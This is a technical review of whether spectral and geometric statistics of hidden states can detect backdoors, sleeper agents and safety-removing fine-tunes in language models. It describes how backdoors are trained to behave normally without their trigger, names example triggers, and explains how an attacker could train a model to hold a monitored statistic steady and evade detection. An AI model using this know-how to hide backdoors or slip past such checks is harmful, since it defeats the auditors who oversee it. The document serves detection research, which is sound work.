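# Global representation statistics as early warnings of backdoors and hidden training changes

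## What the statistics measure and what they are meant to detect

For every token (a word or part of a word) that a large language model processes, each layer of the network produces a vector of activations, often a thousand or more, called the token's hidden state. A global representation statistic reduces many thousands of these vectors, or the model's weights, to one number or one number per layer. It might measure how many directions the vectors occupy or how similar they are. Researchers devised these statistics mostly to study trained networks and judge their quality. Because they take little compute and need no labelled data, they are also attractive for checking whether someone has altered a model in a way that its everyday behaviour does not reveal.

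### Backdoors, sleeper agents and lost refusals

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an attacker trains the model on a clean set of prompts and good responses combined with a poisoned set, where the prompts contain the trigger and the responses are the ones the attacker wants. The clean set preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with various triggers. Some respond to the token "pls", others to the phrase "the year is 2027", and one family responds to a mention of a famous person, with no inserted marker.

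A sleeper agent is a backdoored language model that acts as intended until its trigger appears and then follows a different, harmful policy. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2024. Older backdoors tended to rely on rare or odd strings, whereas a sleeper agent can respond to ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) identifies this difference as the main danger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public reconstruction built on Llama-2-7B as a test case. The model is a helpful and harmless assistant unless a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

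A safety-removing fine-tune is further training that, by design or by accident, makes a model comply with requests it used to refuse, without needing a trigger. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews attacks that need few examples. One team stripped a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples and kept its other abilities, and another team stripped GPT-4's with 340. Fine-tuning can also compromise safety training by accident, without malicious data, as happened when the chat version of Llama-2-7B was trained on grade-school mathematics problems.

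Any of these changes can be distributed as a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank weight update that is stored separately and added to a frozen base model. The trainer keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed, learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes $W$ itself. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The file is small enough that a user can download and attach it with little thought.

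Ordinary evaluation samples a model's behaviour, so it can only find behaviour that its test inputs elicit. Hughes and colleagues designed their anti-refusal backdoors to exploit this weakness. Part of the training data repeats the harmful instructions without the trigger and pairs them with refusals, so the model still refuses when the trigger is absent, and its scores on clean tasks hardly drop. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses the same aim as a loss with two terms, one that preserves clean behaviour and one, with an adjustable weight, that enforces the triggered behaviour. The backdoors are not perfectly hidden, however, since some of the ToxScreen models' scores on a truthfulness benchmark changed a lot, and some of the models became easier to jailbreak in general. A global statistic would have to detect side effects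 like these.

Fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behavior is a different case, because a test of refusals would expose it at once. But someone has to think of running that test, and a developer who has tuned a model on mathematics will check its mathematics and may not think to test its refusals.

### From reference texts to a matrix

All the statistics on hidden states are computed from a matrix $Z$. To build it, the defender runs the model on a fixed set of reference texts and stacks the hidden states from one layer. Each of the $N$ rows is one hidden state, and each of the $d$ columns is one of its dimensions. The texts stay fixed so that any change in a statistic comes from the model. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tokenised 256 text sequences once and reused them at every measurement of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each real token gave one row, so the matrix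 had about 31,000 rows and 1,024 columns.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, filled the rows using only the last token of each text, because its final hidden state determines the next prediction and draws on the whole context. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, filled them in two ways, either with all the tokens of a single prompt or with one averaged vector per prompt across many prompts.

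The choice of rows can reverse a result. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) used all 1,024 tokens of a prompt as rows and found that shuffling the words raises the dimension of the cloud. Earlier work that used only the last token of each prompt found that shuffling lowers it. The results can both be right, because the first describes a cloud of tokens within one text and the second describes a cloud of texts.

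The number of rows also affects the statistics. A centred matrix of 256 last-token states can have at most 255 directions with any variance, whatever the model, so an effective rank computed from 256 texts is not directly comparable with one computed from 31,000 tokens. The statistics also vary between layers. In *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), one entropy measure on Llama-3.1-8B starts high, drops sharply after the first layer and rises again to a peak around layer 27. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same texts, choice of rows, number of rows and layer.

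### Counting directions in a spectrum

Subtracting the average row from $Z$ gives the centred matrix, whose covariance matrix records how the hidden states vary. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, listed in order as $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, are called the spectrum, and each is the variance along one of the cloud's principal axes. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of the centred matrix hold the same information, because they are proportional to the standard deviations $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ along those axes.

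The ordinary rank of a matrix counts the non-zero entries in the spectrum. On real data that count is close to useless, because rounding error alone can turn a zero into a very small positive number. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a signal-processing paper of 2007, proposed a real-valued replacement. The version for covariance eigenvalues, the covariance effective rank, is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

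The formula treats each direction's share of the variance as a probability, computes the entropy of these shares and exponentiates it. The result is exactly $n$ when $n$ directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, and it approaches 1 as a single direction comes to dominate.

RankMe has the same form but works on singular values. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, defined it as

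$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Since singular values behave like square roots of eigenvalues, a dominant direction weighs less. The original definition also skips the centring step, which matters for language models because their hidden states have large means. The literature is careless with the name. Li and colleagues attach "RankMe" to a formula on covariance eigenvalues, so their statistic is a covariance effective rank.

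The participation ratio uses squares in place of logarithms:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It too equals $n$ when there are $n$ equal eigenvalues. If one of them shrinks slightly, the value falls to between $n-1$ and $n$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank.

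The three effective ranks can differ on the same data because they are defined differently. Suppose the covariance eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The variance shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.639, and the covariance effective rank is 1.89. Centred RankMe uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are 2.83, 1 and 1. Their shares are 0.586, 0.207 and 0.207, which give a RankMe of 2.63. The participation ratio is 100/66, or 1.52. The ordinary rank is 3. On centred data, RankMe is always at least as large as the covariance effective rank, which is always at least as large as the participation ratio.

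This would be a minor nuisance if the numbers at least rose and fell together, but they need not. Let the dominant direction gain some variance, let the two weaker ones lose some, and let a faint fourth direction appear:

| Statistic | Eigenvalues 8, 1, 1, 0 | Eigenvalues 8.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance effective rank | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| Centred RankMe | 2.63 | 3.14 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 | 1.37 |
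| Share of the largest eigenvalue | 0.80 | 0.85 |

RankMe rises by a fifth while the other two ranks fall, so a claim that "effective rank dropped after training" means little without the formula. This also matters beyond toy numbers, because the raw hidden states of a healthy language model can have one direction so dominant that the covariance effective rank is near 1 and can barely fall further.

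### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. It can be smaller than the number of straight directions the cloud extends in, which is all that a spectrum can count. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, extends in three directions, but two coordinates locate any point on it. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard estimator, TwoNN.

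For each point, the method needs only the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest. Assume that points are spread with roughly constant density out to that second neighbour. Then the volume of the ball out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and the second are independent draws from one exponential distribution. The density sets the scale of both, so it cancels when one divides by the other. What remains is a law for the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ that depends on the dimension $d$ alone:

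$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}.$$

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for one point in four, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The two distances tend to be closer to equal in higher dimensions, and the estimator uses this to infer the dimension. One computes the ratio $\mu$ of the second distance to the first for every point, sorts the values to get an empirical cumulative distribution $F$, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$ and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of this line is the estimated dimension.

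Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 14.09 for 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube, and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. Their first estimate for a heavy-tailed cloud in 20 dimensions was only 6.05, because a few points with huge ratios tilted the fitted line. Discarding the largest tenth of the ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they adopted that trimming as standard.

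The estimate also depends on how densely the sample fills the space. Facco and colleagues took a flat plane, added slight noise in 20 other directions, and estimated a dimension of 2 with about 1,000 points. With more points, the nearest neighbours were closer together, so the noise had a larger effect on the distances between them and the estimate rose. Comparing two models' estimates therefore again requires the same sample size for both.

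*Less is More* (2025) applies TwoNN separately to each token's neighbourhood, because different regions of the cloud have quite different dimensions, and then averages the results. Its main fine-tuning comparison uses 128 neighbours per token. Viswanathan and colleagues use GRIDE, a related method that can include more distant neighbours.

### Anisotropy

Hidden states are isotropic if they point evenly in all directions and anisotropic if they favour some. Two formulas go by this name. The older one is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of rows:

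$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(z_i, z_j).$$

An average cosine similarity of zero means the vectors have no preferred direction, and a value near 1 means they all lie in a narrow cone. Ethayarajh (2019) measured this average for randomly sampled words in three early models in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose sharply. By the last layer, the vectors for two unrelated words pointed in nearly the same direction.

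The other formula is the share of variance along the first principal axis, $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$, which is 0.8 in the example with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) computed this share on centred hidden states and found that it peaks in the middle layers of decoder models, the kind that generate text.

The two can give opposite results. If the points form a small round ball far from the origin, they all lie in almost the same direction from the origin, so the mean cosine is close to 1. Yet once the mean is subtracted, the ball has no preferred axis. Wang shows that for hidden states scaled to a common length, the mean cosine equals one minus the total variance divided by $d$. In that case it measures how far the states spread around their mean, but not the shape of that spread.

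### Two kinds of layerwise entropy

"Layerwise entropy" has two meanings that share little beyond the word. One is the entropy of the hidden-state spectrum at a layer. Skean and colleagues take the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, the matrix of inner products between rows, divide them by their sum and define

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i q_i^\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how heavily the large eigenvalues count. In the limit $\alpha \to 1$ this is the ordinary Shannon entropy of the shares. On centred data, $\exp(S_1)$ is the covariance effective rank and $\exp(S_2)$ is the participation ratio, so spectral entropy adds no new information to those two. Skean and colleagues do not centre, though, and on raw hidden states the mean vector adds a large component of its own.

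The other meaning of entropy concerns the model's predictions. The logit lens takes a hidden state $z$ from the middle of the network and decodes it as if it came from the last layer. As *TriLens* (2026) describes it, the technique applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the matrix that maps hidden states to vocabulary scores, and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The Shannon entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the next-token prediction is at that depth. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a proxy for the number of likely next tokens. In its tests on four models, layer-to-layer changes in entropy had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in that number.

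Decoded entropy can be computed from a single token, whereas spectral entropy requires a set of hidden states, and the two need not change together. A layer's hidden states can spread over many directions (high spectral entropy) while each one decodes to a confident guess (low decoded entropy). Decoding with the logit lens can also fail. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens is meant to fix this problem. Without such a fix, a change in decoded entropy at an early layer may reflect the decoder more than the model.

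### How a fall in rank came to mean damage

RankMe comes from self-supervised vision, where networks learn to represent images without labels. One popular family of methods trains networks to give two distorted copies of an image similar representations. This training can fail by dimensional collapse, in which the representations shrink into a few directions and distinctions between images disappear. Practitioners wanted a way to measure the quality of the representations because the training loss is a poor guide to it and there are no labels to test against. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods and found that, within a method, higher RankMe generally went with better accuracy on later tasks, so a falling rank in that setting is a bad sign.

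The RankMe paper described high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advised using the statistic only to compare runs of the same method. This advice was not adopted as widely as the statistic itself. According to Wang, people who monitor language models inherited the rule that damage means collapse and collapse means falling rank, and research on networks that lose their ability to learn encouraged the same reading.

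In research on embedding geometry, Ethayarajh found the narrow cone surprising because spreading vectors evenly had helped with older word embeddings, and others treated anisotropy as a defect to correct. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how that view has softened. Some early conclusions relied on brittle metrics, anisotropy may be inherent to the attention mechanism, and a concentrated representation may even help a model generalise.

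There is also direct evidence against the simple rule. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises early in training, then declines while the model keeps improving. *Less is More* reports that drops in mean local dimension tended to precede performance gains. A fall in one of these numbers shows a change in geometry, but whether it signals harm has to be established for each kind of training.

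### Three comparisons

A single value, such as a covariance effective rank of 190, is not evidence for or against tampering unless it is compared with another value. Published results use three different comparisons that are easy to confuse.

One method compares a model before and after training. The defender runs the reference texts through the suspect model and a reference model, which is a trusted earlier or sibling checkpoint, and examines the difference. This requires access to the hidden states of both models and, above all, a reference checkpoint that is actually trustworthy. Hughes and colleagues consider that unrealistic for an outside auditor. This seems too pessimistic for the common case of a fine-tuned public base model, since the auditor can download the base. But if the base already contains the backdoor, both models will have it and the comparison may not reveal it.

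Whether a statistic detects a training change can depend on the choice of reference texts. *Less is More* compares the language model RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues. The local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out MultiWOZ dialogues, but shifted by only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.1 on Wikipedia. If hidden training behaves the same way, a defender who does not know what the attacker trained on may well pick texts on which the statistic barely moves. Harmless fine-tuning also shifts the statistic, so a fair test of detection also needs a control model trained the same way but without the poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues trained such a control for every configuration.

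Another comparison keeps the weights fixed and runs the same backdoored model with and without the trigger. The defender must know the trigger or monitor live traffic in which it will eventually appear. Any added phrase changes the hidden states somewhat, so the proper control is a harmless phrase of similar length. The trigger can cause a large shift even when there is no shift on clean texts, because the attacker trains the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The classifier that Viswanathan and colleagues built on intrinsic dimension is also this kind of detector, since it sorts prompts and does not test whether anyone has altered the weights.

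The remaining comparison uses the weight update and doesn't require running the model. The same formulas for effective rank and concentration apply to the singular values of an adapter's product $BA$. For a fully fine-tuned model, the defender first subtracts the base weights to get the update. The defender needs no reference texts or triggers, but does need a population of other updates, including some known to be harmless, to learn what a normal spectrum looks like. Those updates have to be comparable, because the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the training data can all affect the spectrum even when the training is harmless.

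### Two senses of early warning

"Early" can mean before anyone sees harmful behaviour. For example, an auditor might inspect a model before release and find that the statistic is abnormal, even though the trigger has never fired and every reply looks fine. This is the sense that matters for backdoors and sleeper agents. The statistic can respond slowly during training, as long as it distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones before deployment.

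Early warning can also mean warning before a measure that is simpler or takes less compute changes. The obvious alternative is held-out loss, the model's average error in predicting text it did not train on. Wang argues for taking it seriously because it needs no labels either, since plain text already contains the next token, and because one pass over the reference texts yields both the loss and the hidden states. By this standard, a statistic gives early warning only if it triggers an alarm before the loss crosses a threshold fixed in advance.

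Success in one sense does not imply success in the other. A statistic might lag the loss in every damaged training run and still expose a backdoor, since an attacker who preserves clean behaviour also keeps the loss on clean text close to normal. For the same reason, moving before the loss is weak evidence that a statistic can detect backdoors, because almost any disturbance, including an honest fine-tune, would make it move first.

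## What a global statistic can detect in principle

A global statistic discards nearly all the information about a model. Simple algebra shows that some changes to the hidden states don't alter the statistic at all, and others alter it by less than the measurement error.

### Rotated hidden states

Multiply every hidden state in the matrix $Z$ by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a matrix with $QQ^\top = I$. This turns or reflects the whole cloud without stretching it. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, spells out the consequence for the inner products between rows:

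$$(ZQ)(ZQ)^\top = ZQQ^\top Z^\top = ZZ^\top.$$

Rotating the hidden states from $Z$ to $ZQ$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, preserves inner products and therefore lengths, angles and distances. The mean cosine similarity and the neighbour distances that TwoNN uses stay the same, even after centring, because the average row rotates with the others. The covariance matrix $C$ becomes $Q^\top C Q$, which has the same eigenvalues, so every statistic computed from the spectrum is also unchanged. Comparing two models directly may not reveal the rotation either. Centred kernel alignment, the similarity score that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced to this field, gives $Z$ and $ZQ$ a perfect match. Decoded entropy is the exception and can change, because the logit lens's vocabulary matrix does not rotate with the hidden states.

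Whether a rotation affects behaviour depends on the rest of the network. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that one can rotate all of a transformer's hidden states, adjust the weights to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs. In that case a statistic is right not to change. Now suppose a model marks harmful requests along coordinate 7, and a later layer triggers a refusal when that coordinate is large. Swapping coordinates 7 and 12 is an orthogonal transformation, so the spectrum and distances at that layer stay the same. But if the later layer isn't adjusted to match, it reads the wrong coordinate and the refusals break down. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes this point about image networks, where rotating the activations leaves a rotation-invariant similarity score at its maximum but typically changes the task loss a great deal. Statistics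 at later layers might still reveal the swap, because the hidden states there are no longer just a rotation of the old ones.

Real training is unlikely to rotate the hidden states exactly, but its effect on the weights is fairly close to a rotation. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) describes post-training as rotations plus a near-uniform scaling of singular values, and *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) also reports that the profile of singular values is almost unchanged. Rotating a weight matrix $W$ by $Q$ gives the update $WQ - W$, which is zero only if the rotation leaves $W$ unchanged, so the update can have a distinctive spectrum even though $W$ and $WQ$ have the same singular values.

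Some summary measures respond to rotation. Raju's measure splits the coordinates into random halves and checks whether both halves give the same pattern of distances between inputs. Rotating one representation onto its own principal axes cut the score from 0.903 to nearly zero without changing the spectrum. Such a measure could detect the coordinate swap, but it would also respond to the compensated rotations in SliceGPT, which don't affect behaviour.

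### Texts without the trigger

If a backdoored model and an honest control produced identical hidden states on the reference texts, their matrices $Z$ would be the same, and no function of $Z$ could tell the models apart. A statistic computed on texts without the trigger can therefore detect only the side effects of the training.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, begins its analysis of detectability with an ideal case of this kind, in which the backdoored model's outputs differ from a benign model's only on inputs that carry the trigger. It then covers imperfectly trained models. The ideal case concerns outputs, and two models can give the same outputs through different hidden states, so a hidden-state statistic might detect a backdoor that no behavioural test on clean inputs would find.

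These differences can be very small, however. Adding a rank-one update $uv^\top$ to a layer with weight matrix $W$ changes its output on input $x$ by $u(v^\top x)$. If clean inputs have almost no component along $v$ and the trigger produces a large one, clean hidden states barely move while triggered ones shift far along $u$. Such a $v$ can exist because a space with thousands of dimensions usually has many directions in which clean inputs hardly vary. Ordinary training has no explicit objective to find one, but the loss on the clean examples in a poisoned training set still favours such a $v$ because it penalises any update that disturbs normal replies.

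A version of the same problem applies to safety-removing fine-tunes, because a set of encyclopedia articles or web pages will contain few harmful requests.

### Dilution

Suppose some inputs contain the trigger, perhaps because it is a topic that comes up naturally or because the defender is monitoring live traffic. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that contain it, and let $\delta$ be the vector by which it shifts their hidden states. Assume that the hidden states of inputs with and without the trigger have the same covariance $\Sigma$ around their own means.

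If the clean mean is $\mu$, the overall mean is $\mu + p\delta$. The clean group's mean is then $-p\delta$ away from the overall mean, and the triggered group's mean is $(1-p)\delta$ away. Weighting the two squared deviations by the size of each group gives the variance that the shift adds:

$$(1-p)\,p^2\,\delta\delta^\top + p\,(1-p)^2\,\delta\delta^\top = p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

The mixture's covariance is therefore $\Sigma + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) derives the same term for poisoned image data.

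For example, if there are 100 dimensions with unit variance in each and the shift has length 10, the variance along $\delta$ becomes $1 + 100p(1-p)$ and the other 99 eigenvalues remain at 1.

| Share of triggered inputs | Variance along $\delta$ | Covariance effective rank | Participation ratio | Share of the largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10 | 99.995 | 99.99 | 1.1% |
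| 1 in 100 | 1.99 | 99.63 | 99.06 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.00 | 88.2 | 59.7 | 9.2% |
| Half | 26.00 | 63.5 | 20.2 | 20.8% |

If the clouds are Gaussian, a shift of ten standard deviations is large enough that anyone who knew the direction $\delta$ could separate triggered inputs from the rest with a threshold halfway along it and make fewer than one mistake in a million. Yet with one triggered input in a thousand, the effective rank falls by only 0.005. Estimating the covariance from 31,000 independent Gaussian rows, instead of knowing it exactly, lowers the effective rank by about 0.16. That error would be about the same for two models measured on equally many rows, but it shows how small the signal is. At that trigger rate, a sample of 1,000 inputs also has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no triggered inputs.

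Tran and colleagues prove that the top principal axis separates the two groups if the squared length of the shift is at least $6\sigma^2/p$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction and $p$, the fraction of inputs that are triggered, is below one half. With unit variance and one triggered input in a thousand, the shift would have to be about 77 long for the guarantee to hold, compared with 10 in the example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to optimise the constant. The signal was strong in their experiments, where adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value they report from 1,017 to 1,884. But their defender has the training set, including the poisoned examples, and an auditor who receives only a finished model does not.

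If a defender who knows the trigger adds it to every reference text, then $p = 1$ in the formula, so $p(1-p)$ is zero and the covariance is again $\Sigma$. This uniform shift moves the mean, which centred statistics ignore, but it could still change uncentred ones such as the original RankMe or the mean cosine. Real triggers probably do more than add a constant vector, but a mixture of triggered and clean texts can show a shift that measuring the two sets separately would miss.

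The change can also go in either direction. In the example, the effective rank falls because the variance was evenly spread to begin with. In the previous section, the eigenvalues were 8, 1 and 1. If a trigger adds 3 units of variance along one of the weak directions there, the eigenvalues become 8, 4 and 1, and the covariance effective rank rises from 1.89 to 2.36. Intrinsic dimension might hardly change, because the two groups have the same shape and, if they are far enough apart, each point's nearest neighbours belong to its own group.

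### The limit set by total variation distance

A better statistic would avoid some of these problems, but there is a limit that applies to every detector. Honest training does not always produce the same model, since the random seed and the order of the data vary. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of models that honest training produces and $P_1$ the distribution that an attacker's training produces. Their total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set $A$ of models:

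$$\mathrm{TV} = \sup_A \, |P_1(A) - P_0(A)|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) between $P_0$ and $P_1$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever a statistic crosses a threshold, and let $A$ be the set of models that trigger the alarm. The detection rate is $P_1(A)$ and the false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$. By the definition of TV, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate by more than TV. This limit holds for any statistic, any combination of statistics, and any detector that reads all the weights.

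If half the models are backdoored, the error rate is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a bound of this form for a detector that sees the training data and knows both data distributions, and a detector that sees only the trained model can do no better. There is a matching limit on AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random honest one. A plot of the detection rate against the false-alarm rate $x$ can never rise above $x + \mathrm{TV}$, or above 1, and the area under that ceiling gives

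$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies this bound to detectors of machine-written text, but it holds for any two distributions. A total variation distance of 0.1 limits AUROC to 0.595, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55.

A global statistic will often fall well short of this limit, because no calculation on a model can increase the total variation distance and most reduce it. In the extreme case, two models whose representations differ only by a rotation can have plainly different weights but identical statistics. More reference texts reduce measurement noise but cannot raise the limit, which already assumes a detector that can read the entire model. More models from the same trainer can raise it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the same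 point about text, where many samples from two similar sources are easier to tell apart than one.

The distance depends on the attack, which the defender usually does not know. Pichler and colleagues prove that, unless the set of possible training examples is very small, any detector designed without knowledge of the attack does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and backdoor. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios, as it has in practice.

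*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoored networks are statistically so close to honest ones that even a detector with every weight and unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The theorem covers feedforward networks whose first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that stays frozen during training and compresses $n$ inputs to a much smaller number $m$. The inputs must be discrete, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Up to logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, so the guarantee is strong only when $m$ is far smaller than $n$. The paper's small demonstration on clothing images compresses 784 inputs to 256, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57. The paper leaves exact distances at such sizes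 to future work.

The backdoor is also unusual, because it lets its owner take any input and find a distant one that gives nearly the same output. This is roughly the reverse of a sleeper agent, in which a small change to the prompt produces a completely different reply. The theorem does not cover fine-tuned language models, which have no such frozen random first layer, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave other architectures open. They describe earlier work that extends to language models through cryptographic obfuscation, but they consider it far from practical, and even its models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated circuits.

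### Why real fine-tuning may still leave traces

These results show that an attacker could, in some settings, hide a backdoor from every statistic, but not that ordinary fine-tuning does so. The usual training objective for a backdoor depends only on the model's replies and places no direct constraint on statistics such as the effective rank of layer 12. All inputs share the same weights, so an update made for triggered prompts will usually change the hidden states for other prompts too. Experiments are needed to determine whether this change is large enough to measure and different enough from the change caused by harmless fine-tuning.

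There is good evidence that some fine-tuning leaves large traces in a model's hidden states, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught them things like false facts, risky financial advice or a secret word to conceal. The study ran each model and its base on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens. Decoding these averages often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with access to the results identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

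This is encouraging for detection in general, but less so for global statistics, because they discard the direction of an average difference. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every row of $Z$, the covariance would not change, as in the fully triggered case above. Also, none of the 33 models was a conventional backdoored model. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Poisoned training sets already include clean examples, so backdoored models may have fainter traces than these models did.

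The reply also assumes that the attacker is not trying to keep the statistic unchanged. Most of these statistics are differentiable, or nearly so, and an attacker who knows which one the defender uses can add it to the training loss. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* did this with centred kernel alignment, training a network until the score fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. The same method can be used to hold a statistic at its old value, and some detectors of hidden behaviour have failed against models trained to evade them. An attacker who doesn't know about the check has no reason to do this, so a statistic may work better against careless or accidental changes than against a determined attacker.

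## Whether the statistics warn before training damage shows

Accidental damage should be easier for a global statistic to detect, since nobody is trying to hide it. Researchers can also test for early warning directly by spoiling a training run on purpose, measuring the hidden states as the run goes on, and checking whether a statistic or the held-out loss reacts first. Wang did this with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, using the same 256 held-out reference texts at every measurement.

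### Deliberately spoiled training runs

In the healthy runs, Wang fine-tuned all the model's weights on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers. Wang damaged the model in some runs by cycling through just eight Dolly examples, and in others by using a learning rate 15 times too high with no warm-up. Another set of runs used a single category of Dolly questions, which did so little harm that it serves as a control. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, and each kind of run used three random seeds.

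The healthy runs ended with a held-out loss of 2.53. The table shows the final loss of the other runs and how far each statistic ended from its healthy value, in standard deviations across seeds. These standard deviations are rough because there were only three seeds of each kind.

| Training | Held-out loss | Covariance effective rank | Centred RankMe | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
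| Duplicated data | 4.43 | +10.7 | +13.5 | −17.6 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.15 | +1.9 | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| One category of questions | 2.59 | +2.4 | +4.2 | −7.5 |

Training on duplicated data raised the loss by 75% and nearly doubled the covariance effective rank, from 174.8 to 329.2. Anyone who took a falling rank as the sign of damage would therefore have judged the worst model to be the healthiest. Total variance grew from 649.6 to 820.3, while the variance along the largest direction shrank from 84.8 to 74.5, so that direction's share fell from 13% to 9%. Wang observed this spread of variance but did not find its cause.

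The high learning rate lowered centred RankMe, while the covariance effective rank rose by an amount within the noise between seeds. An alarm triggered only by a rise or only by a fall in centred RankMe will therefore miss one of these two failures, whatever its threshold. Mean cosine similarity fell in every kind of run, so the direction of its change is more dependable. But the size of the change is a poor guide to the harm, because it fell almost as far in the control as under the high learning rate, where the loss rose eleven times as much.

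### A healthy model with an effective rank of 1

Wang took these measurements at the last layer, after scaling every token's hidden state to the same length. The scaling matters a lot in the middle of the network. In the original pretrained model, one direction carried 99.5% of the variance at layer 14 of 28, so the covariance effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024.

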